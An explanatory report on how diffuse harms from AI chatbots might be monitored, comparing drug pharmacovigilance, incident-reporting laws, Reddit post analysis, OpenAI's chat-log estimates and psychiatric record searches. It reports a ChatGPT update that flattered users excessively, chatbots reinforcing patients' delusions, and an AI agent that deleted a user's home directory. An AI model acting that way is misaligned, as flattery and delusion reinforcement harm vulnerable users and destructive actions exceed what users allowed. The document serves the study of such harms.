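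Whether there has been "no return" depends on how finely the program divides the series. With a more sensitive setting, it finds five periods instead of three. The large jump then comes in January 2023, and from February 2025 excess risk drops to 0.05, close to average, even though incidents reached a record 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the drop to rapid growth in bookmarks and leave open whether the harm per exposure really fell. A bookmark index cannot settle that, because a programmer may bookmark a tool and never use it, while someone with a commercial app can make hundreds of deepfakes without visiting GitHub. The labels are also unstable, since the 43 months count as "endemic unmitigated" under a simplified set of phases and "endemic mitigated" under the original six. The evidence does support a steep rise in 2023, which is visible in the raw counts.

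### How drug regulators mine voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked for decades with reports that share many of these defects. They often don't know how many patients took a drug or what share of bad reactions anyone reported. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, needs neither number. It takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction and divides it by the same share for all other drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 100,000 reports:

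| | Slow heartbeat | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Slow heartbeat makes up 3 percent of the reports on drug X (30 of 1,000) and 1 percent of the reports on other drugs (990 of 99,000), so the ratio is 3. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, a study of a dangerous reaction to psychiatric medicines, describes this ratio as the European Medicines Agency's index and gives the usual criteria for a signal. The ratio must be at least 2, at least three reports must list the reaction with the drug, and the chi-squared statistic, which grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation, must be at least 4. Here the statistic is about 37, so drug X would raise a signal.

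A large database contains so many pairs of drugs and reactions that some will meet these criteria by chance. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS*, which screened the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug reports from 2025, therefore gave priority to pairs with at least ten reports. The ratio does not measure risk. Three percent of the reports on drug X mention a slow heartbeat, but the share of patients on the drug who had one could be far smaller.

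The method cancels out some common distortions. If twice as many people take drug X, reports of every kind of side effect should roughly double, so each one's share should stay the same. The same happens if doctors become twice as willing to report any problem with the drug. But publicity about one particular reaction does not cancel out. In the New Zealand venlafaxine episode, suicidal thoughts went from under 10 percent of side-effect reports to about 30 percent after television mentioned them, though the drug had not changed.

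To use this method on AI, regulators would need reports that name the product and preferably its version. They would also need a shared vocabulary, so that one person's "addiction" and another's "overuse" are counted as the same harm, and many reports of mundane problems to form the denominator. The AI Incident Database has 1,460 incidents across all types of AI and harm, which leaves very few for any one product and harm. The proportions in the database would also depend on which stories editors chose to run.

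Harms that all products share are a larger problem. If every popular chatbot made its heavy users lonelier to the same extent, loneliness would make up a similar share of each chatbot's reports, and every ratio would be close to 1. The method can pick out a chatbot that is worse than its rivals, but it would miss loneliness that they all caused equally. Comparing chatbots with social media or video games might reveal it, but only if people report problems with those products in the same way, which is doubtful.

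### Proposals for reporting AI harms

Several groups want a reporting system for AI like the ones for drugs and aircraft. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing systems, most run by or with US agencies, and recommends a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily. Those who report honestly would get legal protection, as in the US aviation system, which shields pilots from some penalties if they disclose their own mistakes.

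The argument for starting with narrow criteria is that vague ones flood an agency with trivial reports and hide the important ones. But slow harms would then be left to voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports cannot show the size of a risk without data on usage, and that a system works only if people can recognize a reportable event. Abraham and colleagues would instead require reports of every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. Under either proposal, a person whose mood has declined over two years may have no event to report.

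Experience with medical AI suggests that requiring reports is not enough to produce good data. Manufacturers and hospitals must already tell the FDA about certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that use AI. Price (2026) describes the results in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Ninety-eight percent concerned five devices, though the agency had authorized 950 by August 2024, and most described the problem only as "malfunction". Among reports on medical devices of all kinds, almost a third arrive late, and most of the late ones are more than six months overdue.

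Price's more basic objection is that even a perfect system of this kind would collect only individual failures that somebody recognized. A program that performs slightly worse for one group of patients harms them without any single failure that a nurse or doctor would think to report. Detecting this harm requires data on all patients, including those for whom nothing seemed to go wrong.

### What the law requires

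The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of some AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | In force |
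| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor performance after release | Awaiting the delayed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Awaiting the delayed high-risk rules |
| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
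| New York, RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Report similar events | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Legislators adopted the delay on June 29, 2026 in a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* counts monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk obligations, so Articles 72 and 73 should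 have little practical effect before those dates.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also give the AI Office sole supervision of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, as many popular chatbots do, and send it some of the serious-incident reports. This could bring together information that would otherwise be scattered among national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that the original Act does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports.

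A diffuse harm would be unlikely to trigger any of the reporting duties. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might qualify, but a 1 percent rise in depression across a region would not obviously count as an "incident". Under Article 73, a company has to report only once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. If a common illness became slightly more common, no company could tell which patients its product had affected. Lost skills and displaced workers do not fit the definition unless some other law has been broken.

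The format of the companies' reports would also be awkward for a slow harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models that asked companies to set out "the chain of events" behind a serious incident and its root cause. This would be hard to do for a harm such as dependence that grows gradually over two years, because it has no obvious chain of events.

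The American laws are narrower still. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A harm that cost a million people $2,000 each would exceed the financial threshold but would not be a single incident. Neither state requires companies to make their reports public.

Article 72 comes closest to surveillance, because it requires providers to collect and analyze data throughout a system's life without waiting for an incident. A lender's software supplier might discover through this monitoring that its model had been marking down applicants from certain postcodes. If the pattern amounted to unlawful discrimination, it could be reportable under Article 73. The code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar monitoring requirement. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies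 how to analyze the data. A provider might rely largely on customer complaints, and rejected applicants who do not know that a model scored them have little reason to complain.

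## Early traces in complaints, posts and chat logs

Incident reports depend on somebody recognizing a harm and connecting it with AI, but syndromic signals don't. When a stomach infection spreads through a town, many people buy a diarrhea remedy before they see a doctor, and the pharmacy records the sale whether or not anyone suspects an outbreak. Calls to health helplines can provide a similar signal.

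These traces appear early because they don't depend on a doctor's visit, a laboratory result or a filed report. According to Getsova and Rangelova, sales of diarrhea remedies have risen about two weeks before doctors confirmed an outbreak, and unusual sales of fever and cough medicines about three days before emergency departments detected the illness. The traces are unspecific for the same reason, since a cough may mean influenza, a cold or smoke in the air. Emergency-department data performed best in their review, with an average sensitivity of 47 percent and specificity of 92 percent. These are rough averages from very different studies, but they suggest that even the best of these sources misses about half of cases.

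Some traces are more specific than others. *Drug sales data analysis for outbreak detection of infectious diseases*, a literature review, points out that sales are more informative when people use a drug for only one disease. Analysts also have to allow for changes in how many people use a service. *Developing influenza and respiratory syncytial virus activity thresholds for syndromic surveillance* explains that analysts in England measure calls about a symptom to the NHS 111 health line as a percentage of all calls, so that a rise in total calls does not look like an outbreak.

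The method also works for some harms that are not infectious. Emergency visits for asthma and breathing trouble have risen during spells of dirty air, according to *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution*. Like AI, pollution reaches many people at once without being contagious. But a spell of dirty air lasts only days, so analysts can compare counts before, during and after it.

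AI has at least four possible counterparts to these signals:

| Signal | Who holds it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Online platforms, and researchers who collect posts | The writer must have noticed a problem |
| Helpline contacts | Crisis lines and health services | Staff must ask about AI and record the answer |
| Product complaints | The AI company | Many concern minor annoyances |
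| Chat logs | The AI company | Signs of illness in a chat do not show what caused them |

Emails from users gave OpenAI one of its first signs of AI-associated psychosis. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of strange messages from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman asked colleagues to look into them. The senders were not reporting a harm, and many were probably delighted, so an incident database would not have recorded their emails. At the time, OpenAI was searching chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

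Complaints are most useful for detecting harm when a product changes suddenly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot flatter users so heavily that they complained at once, and the company withdrew it within two days. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which its CEO, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. The default chatbot therefore kept a milder form of the same fault.

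### The Reddit study

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, made the largest attempt so far to turn public posts into a signal. They worked at Google and used one of its language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to sort posts from the discussion site Reddit. The work had five steps:

1. The researchers labeled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for recognizing a post about AI harm.
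2. They ran the model on a sample of posts from all active subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) in May and June 2026. They picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of harm posts, then refined the instructions with 310 more hand-labeled posts.
3. They applied the final instructions to 5.7 million posts from those subreddits, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model kept about 575,000, or 10 percent.
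4. The model summarized each of these posts and extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks". It merged similar phrases and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subnodes (narrower types of harm).
5. It then assigned each post to one or more categories.

All of this cost about $3,500 in computing. The researchers gave the model no existing list of AI risks, so that it could pick up harms that experts had overlooked. They then compared the resulting categories with a list of 24 risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Reddit categories covered 13 of these fully and 8 partly, but missed concentration of power, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. The posts also revealed grief over discontinued AI companions, which is not on the MIT list.

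Most of the posts do not describe serious harm. Forty-five percent express frustration with a product, often along with another problem, 16 percent concern errors and fabrications, and 14 percent concern psychological distress. About half of the 82,000 distress posts are about anxiety over AI itself, such as fear of losing a career. Another 19,100 concern addiction or dependence, 8,500 concern grief over a lost companion, and 5,400 concern severe mental health crises. A surveillance system that counted "psychological harm from AI" as one category would mainly track worry about the future.

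The researchers describe three patterns over time:

- **Spikes.** Posts about lost companions jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller spikes followed changes at Character.AI, a service that offers AI characters.
- **Rapid growth.** Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, climbed steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.
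- **Steady growth.** Posts about exaggerated claims for AI took up a rising share of the collection throughout the 18 months. Many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use tools that did not work well enough.

The grief spikes are clear partly because the complaint is specific. Low mood has many causes, but people rarely mourn a chatbot unless it has changed. Rowe and colleagues note that such changes were visible in the data within days. However, they ran the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first spike, and already knew when the models had changed. The protests were also obvious without a pipeline, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a time in response to them. A fairer test would run the system every week and record what it flagged before anyone knew the explanation.

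The total number of harm posts rose over the 18 months, but the choice of subreddits probably exaggerates the growth. The researchers selected subreddits by their content in the last two months of the period, so they would have missed a forum that was full of complaints about AI in early 2025 but quiet by May 2026, and could have included one where complaints began in 2026. Choosing subreddits by their content in early 2025 as well would show how much of the rise comes from the selection.

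The denominator is also a weak point. To allow for the overall rise, Rowe and colleagues express each harm as a share of all harm posts, so one harm's share can grow just because people complain less about another. Following the English practice with helpline calls, they could instead divide by all posts in the same forums, including those unrelated to harm. That would still measure how often Reddit users write about a harm, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

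Slow-onset harms are harder to find this way than the three patterns suggest. Over 70 percent of the posts describe a harm to the writer, who must have noticed it to write about it. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may eventually post about it, perhaps after trying and failing to stop. Lost skills and hidden harms are likely to be missing from the posts, just as they are missing from incident databases.

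### How many posts the filter missed

The counts also depend on how well the model separated harm posts from the rest. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. They judged 35 of the kept posts to be about AI harm, which gives a precision, or positive predictive value, of 0.70. They found one harm post among the rejected ones, so Rowe and colleagues report a recall, or sensitivity, of 35 / 36 = 0.97.

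That figure would be right if the model had kept half of all posts, as in the check. It actually rejected nine posts for every one it kept, so each error among the rejected posts stands for nine times as many posts as an error among the kept ones. Scaling each half of the check to its real size gives a different result:

| | In the check | Scaled to all posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept, about AI harm | 35 of 50 | 402,000 |
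| Kept, not about AI harm | 15 of 50 | 172,000 |
| Rejected, about AI harm | 1 of 50 | 104,000 |
| Rejected, not about AI harm | 49 of 50 | 5,076,000 |

Recall is then 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000), or about 0.8, so the filter missed roughly one harm post in five. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed post in a sample of 50 rejected posts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.05 to 10.7 percent, so the filter could have missed as few as 3,000 harm posts or as many as 550,000, and recall could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99. Checking 2,000 rejected posts instead of 50 would narrow the recall range to about 0.74 to 0.84 if the miss rate stayed at 2 percent.

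Missed posts matter most for rare harms. If one in 20 of the estimated 104,000 missed posts concerned a severe mental health crisis, including them would nearly double the count of such posts. Rowe and colleagues accepted false positives in order to miss fewer posts, and relied on later sorting to remove them. But the sorting put only about 22,000 posts under "Other", so most of the estimated 172,000 false positives probably remain in the harm categories.

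A constant error rate would distort trends little, for the reason German and colleagues give about steady sensitivity, but nobody has checked whether the filter's error rate is constant. The researchers refined its instructions on posts from subreddits they had chosen for their mid-2026 content, so the filter may be worse at recognizing the products and slang of early 2025. Hand-checking a few hundred posts from each quarter would take modest effort and show whether the error rate changes over time.

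### What OpenAI found in its chat logs

Chat logs can reveal distress that users have never mentioned in public. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of conversation, including the suicide figure that Mengesha and colleagues used. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
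|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so they can't be added together. For suicide, the two percentages also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

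To make the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and had outside clinicians review them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analyzed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The announcement does not give the sample's size or a margin of error.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results substantially. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If no users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them would still produce a rate of 0.1 percent, which is higher than the 0.07 percent that OpenAI found. OpenAI acknowledged accepting some false positives to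 catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the detector's precision or recall, so outsiders can't correct for its errors.

Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and many would have had the same symptoms without one. The estimates also cover only one week at a time. The 560,000 users might be largely the same people each week, with a persistent problem, or mostly new people, in which case far more are affected over a year. OpenAI could find out by following the same accounts over several months, without naming anyone.

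The estimate may leave out people at an earlier stage. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest 5 to 15 percent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people show no signs of psychosis in a given week, but a flattering chatbot may affect them gradually.

Still, the logs reveal far more than news reports do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. OpenAI's estimate of the number of people who showed possible signs of psychosis in a single week is more than 10,000 times as large, although a possible sign is much less than a documented crisis.

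### Later figures

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07 percent, about 630,000 people a week would have been in that group. The share could have fallen after the safety updates or risen as new kinds of users joined, but OpenAI's May safety update gave no new estimate.

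OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, found that they spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The 2 percent figure is more informative than the average because, in an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That study does not show that heavy use was the cause. In a hypothetical population of 10 million teenage users, 2 percent would be 200,000 people.

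According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many chats would end within five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from some users at random and compare the two groups.

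### Access and privacy

An AI company holds the signal and the denominator, and outsiders usually see only what it chooses to publish. Governments can force some disclosure. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* reports. In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such investigations may produce documents about past decisions, but surveillance needs the same figures every month.

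Chat logs are also among the most private records people create. One Reddit user in the study by Rowe and colleagues had used a chatbot as a therapist for intrusive thoughts. The user then deleted the chat history and the account, but was still terrified that the chats would leak or that someone would tell the police. Such fears can also distort the signal. If users learn that a company searches their chats for signs of suicidal intent, some will stop mentioning it, and the count will fall even though nobody is better off.

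Companies can lower the risk by having software classify the chats and releasing only totals. OpenAI did this in a study of how people use ChatGPT and said that no researcher had to read individual conversations, according to Albany Advertiser's *ChatGPT's most searched*. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* gives the share of messages on a given kind of task by country, and one set of estimates for the second quarter of 2026 covers 126 countries. A similar quarterly table for signs of distress seems technically feasible, but the numbers would be much smaller, and the company would have to omit or combine small countries so that no one could be identified.

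Nobody can check the classifier from totals alone. The Reddit filter's weakness came to light because two people read 100 posts and published what they found. To check a psychosis detector, someone qualified would have to read private conversations, including many that the detector did not flag. Users could volunteer their chats, but volunteers may differ from other users. Independent clinicians could instead read a small random sample of chats inside the company, with names and other identifying details removed, and publish only the error rates.

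Totals also hide slow change in individuals. A person may become steadily more isolated over a year without writing anything alarming in any one chat. In May 2026, OpenAI began to address a related problem, danger that builds up across conversations, with "safety summaries". These are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence toward others, but not loneliness or dependence. ChatGPT uses them to respond to individual users, not to monitor a population. Extending them to milder harms would mean keeping sensitive notes on many more people.

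### When a company measures its own harm

OpenAI decides what counts as a sign of distress, which chats to sample and whether to publish the result, and it earns money from the use it is measuring. The company chose the April 2025 update partly because test users came back to it more often, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to please. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published the prevalence estimates, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

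None of this shows that the estimates are wrong. A company that only wanted to look good would probably not have announced that over a million of its users a week show signs of suicidal intent. The more likely danger is that the company measures some things and neglects others, or stops publishing when a trend worsens. Staffing is also a limit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

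Outsiders can check part of a company's monitoring by testing the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

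Such tests show how a chatbot responds to invented conversations, so outsiders can use them to estimate the harm per exposure. Only the company can measure the exposure, by counting how many real teenagers have similar conversations.

Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring companies to publish the same few measures each quarter, with definitions, sample sizes and error rates, and by letting outsiders check a sample. When a company changes its detector, it could run the old and new versions on the same chats for a while so analysts could tell a change in users from a change in method. The CDC was able to make a similar distinction when it widened its definition of AIDS, because it also counted the cases that met the old definition.

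## Watching a few places closely: sentinel sites

Researchers who can't see a company's chat logs can still study the people who come to a clinic. Sentinel networks do this by collecting regular reports from a few chosen sites. Psychiatric services in Denmark and Tennessee have produced the first clinic-based results on chatbots by searching notes their clinicians had already written.

### Influenza and HIV

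France's Sentinelles network tracks influenza through general practitioners, who report patients with a sudden fever above 39°C, muscle pain and respiratory symptoms. This case definition doesn't require a laboratory test. Even a site with few cases can be useful. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* (Gerbier-Colomban, Potinet-Pagliaroli and Metzger, 2014) examined a hospital in Lyon whose emergency department usually recorded no more than six influenza visits a week, even during seasonal outbreaks. Its counts still followed the regional seasonal trends. A slow harm would be much harder to follow with so few cases, because it may grow by a few percent a year, whereas influenza multiplies within weeks.

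HIV is a closer model, since people can carry the virus for years without knowing it. Health ministries test blood from pregnant women at selected public antenatal clinics, usually at the same time of year. The clinics already draw blood for other purposes, and the laboratory tests a sample for HIV without the woman's name. The laboratory tests every sample, so the count of infections does not depend on a nurse suspecting HIV. *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys* (Gouws, Mishra and Fowler, 2008) reports more than 600 such sites in sub-Saharan Africa in 2006.

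Many countries put their first sites in places where they already knew of HIV cases. This is a sensible way to find an epidemic, but it overstates how common the infection is nationally. It also distorts the trend when countries add sites. If two clinics each find 10 percent of women infected, and the ministry adds two clinics at 4 percent, the average drops from 10 to 7 percent even though infection has not fallen at any clinic. Modelers handle this by assuming that infection rates at all sites in a region rise and fall together, and by estimating a separate level for each site.

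### How far off the clinics were

Household surveys began to include HIV tests in 2001, which let researchers check the clinics' figures. *Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys* (Montana, Mishra and Hong, 2008) compares the two sources for five countries. The figures are the percentage of women aged 15 to 49 with HIV. The first column comes from the clinics and the other two from household surveys.

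| Country | Women at sentinel clinics | Women living within 15 km of one | All women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethiopia | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Kenya | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Malawi | 16.9 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Tanzania | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Uganda | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In Ethiopia, the estimate of HIV prevalence from sentinel clinics was almost three times the national figure. Most of the gap disappears among women who lived near a clinic, so the estimate was fairly accurate for the areas around the clinics. Those areas didn't represent the whole country, because sentinel clinics tend to be in towns or along main roads, where HIV was more common. In Uganda, the estimate from clinics was too low.

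Tanzania's antenatal clinics found 8.7 percent of women infected with HIV, close to the household survey's 8.6 percent for the same area, because two large errors happened to cancel out. Among women under 25, the clinics found 7.4 percent infected and the survey found 2.6 percent. Among women aged 35 to 49, the clinics found 6.7 percent and the survey 13.2 percent. Young women at an antenatal clinic have all been sexually active, unlike many others their age, which raises the clinics' figure. HIV can also make pregnancy less likely, so older women with the virus may be missing from the clinics. A site's total can therefore be right only because its errors cancel, and it will become wrong if the mix of ages changes.

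Gouws and colleagues compared HIV prevalence estimates from clinics and household surveys in 26 countries. In the median country, the survey figure was about four-fifths of the clinic figure, in both towns and the countryside. They advised countries without a survey to multiply their clinic figures by 0.8. This works on average but can fail badly for a single country. In the rural Central African Republic, it would have lowered the clinic estimate from 15.4 to 12.3 percent, but the survey found 4.7. In urban Chad, it would have lowered the estimate from 4.9 to 3.9 percent, but the survey found 7.0. Zimbabwe needed no correction. *Comparison of HIV Prevalence Estimates for Zimbabwe from Antenatal Clinic Surveillance (2006)* (Gonese, Dzangare and colleagues, 2010) found a prevalence of 17.9 percent at the clinics and 18.1 percent among all adults.

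Errors of this size affected national policy. India cut its estimate of people living with HIV from 5.7 million to 2.5 million in 2007, as better data became available. Countries kept using the clinics anyway, because household surveys are too expensive to run every year. Clinic data show whether HIV is rising or falling, and occasional surveys correct the estimate of how common it is.

### Two searches of psychiatric records

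The Danish study covers the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Three researchers from Aarhus University searched 10.7 million notes from the records of 53,974 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, as Petrova explains in *AI and mental health* (2026). They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated by ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read these notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They found such signs in 38 patients.

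Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The researchers could not publish numbers below five for the remaining categories, such as mania and depression, because someone might recognize the patients. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

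The search would have missed notes that said only "AI" or named another product. Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the period, but that does not show how fast the harm grew. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also suspects that the 38 patients are "the tip of the iceberg".

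The Vanderbilt researchers, whose work appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, used broader search terms, including plain "AI", and a narrower definition of harm. Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains that they discarded any record without a primary diagnosis involving psychosis. From more than 578,000 visits between December 2022 and April 2026, this left 187 visits by 73 patients, as Лищук reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026), a Russian account of the study. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups:

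| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot use worsened symptoms (AI-associated psychosis) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI-associated psychosis, using four categories they had set in advance. In 18 cases the chatbot was an amplifier, reinforcing distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion. In three it was a catalyst, setting off new symptoms in someone previously healthy, and in one it was a co-author, developing a harmful story with the patient.

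A chatbot was a catalyst in only three cases, although 17 patients were in their first episode. Most of these patients had probably begun to develop symptoms before the chatbot reinforced them. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said that people in the early stages of psychosis "are hungry for answers", according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could partly reflect how doctors take notes. A doctor looking for the cause of a first episode has more reason to record chatbot use than one treating a patient with a 20-year history of schizophrenia.

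The study covers a single medical center, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system. Its rate of 0.013 percent is easy to misread because it is a share of everyone who received mental health care, although only patients with psychosis could count as cases. If, say, 5 percent of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be about 0.26 percent.

Vanderbilt resembles the early HIV sites in one respect. According to Psychiatric News, its clinicians searched the records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. A center that investigates because it has seen cases is likely to find more than the average center would. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. Neither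 impression is strong evidence on its own. At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinic with 5,000 mental health patients would record fewer than one case on average in 40 months, so most clinics of that size would see no wave even if the problem were equally common at all of them.

### What clinicians don't ask

The most serious weakness of both searches is that neither service systematically asked patients about chatbots. An HIV program that worked this way would count only women who happened to mention that they might be infected.

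Clinics can measure patients' chatbot use by asking about it directly. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), Diel, Weber and colleagues asked every new patient at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic in Essen, Germany, whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, about mental health. Of the 812 diagnosed patients who answered between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30 percent) said yes.

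In Central Denmark, 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23 percent) had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The German share is about 130 times as high. Under-recording does not explain all of the gap, because the Danish period began before ChatGPT existed and the two clinics treat different patients. Clinicians have little reason to note that someone once asked ChatGPT about sleep, and are more likely to record harmful use. The Danish study therefore probably missed a smaller share of harms than of users, though nobody knows how much smaller.

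The German questionnaire also included a question about crises. Of the 197 users who answered it, 121 had turned to a chatbot during a personal crisis, and 82 of those had not found it helpful. A search for delusions would miss this finding. It doesn't show that the chatbot harmed these users, but a clinic could follow their outcomes.

Another 236 patients skipped the main question. The overall share would be 46 percent if all of them had used a chatbot for mental health, and 23 percent if none had. Diel and colleagues predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5 percent of them had used one, almost the same share as among those who answered. That is reassuring only if patients didn't skip the question out of embarrassment about their chatbot use, and age, sex and diagnosis can't show whether they did.

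### A survey of blog readers

Clinics miss people who never seek care. One way to find them is to ask many people about everyone they know. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 post on the psychiatrist-written blog Astral Codex Ten, used a survey of readers to do this. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. Respondents reported whether they, a family member, a co-worker or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

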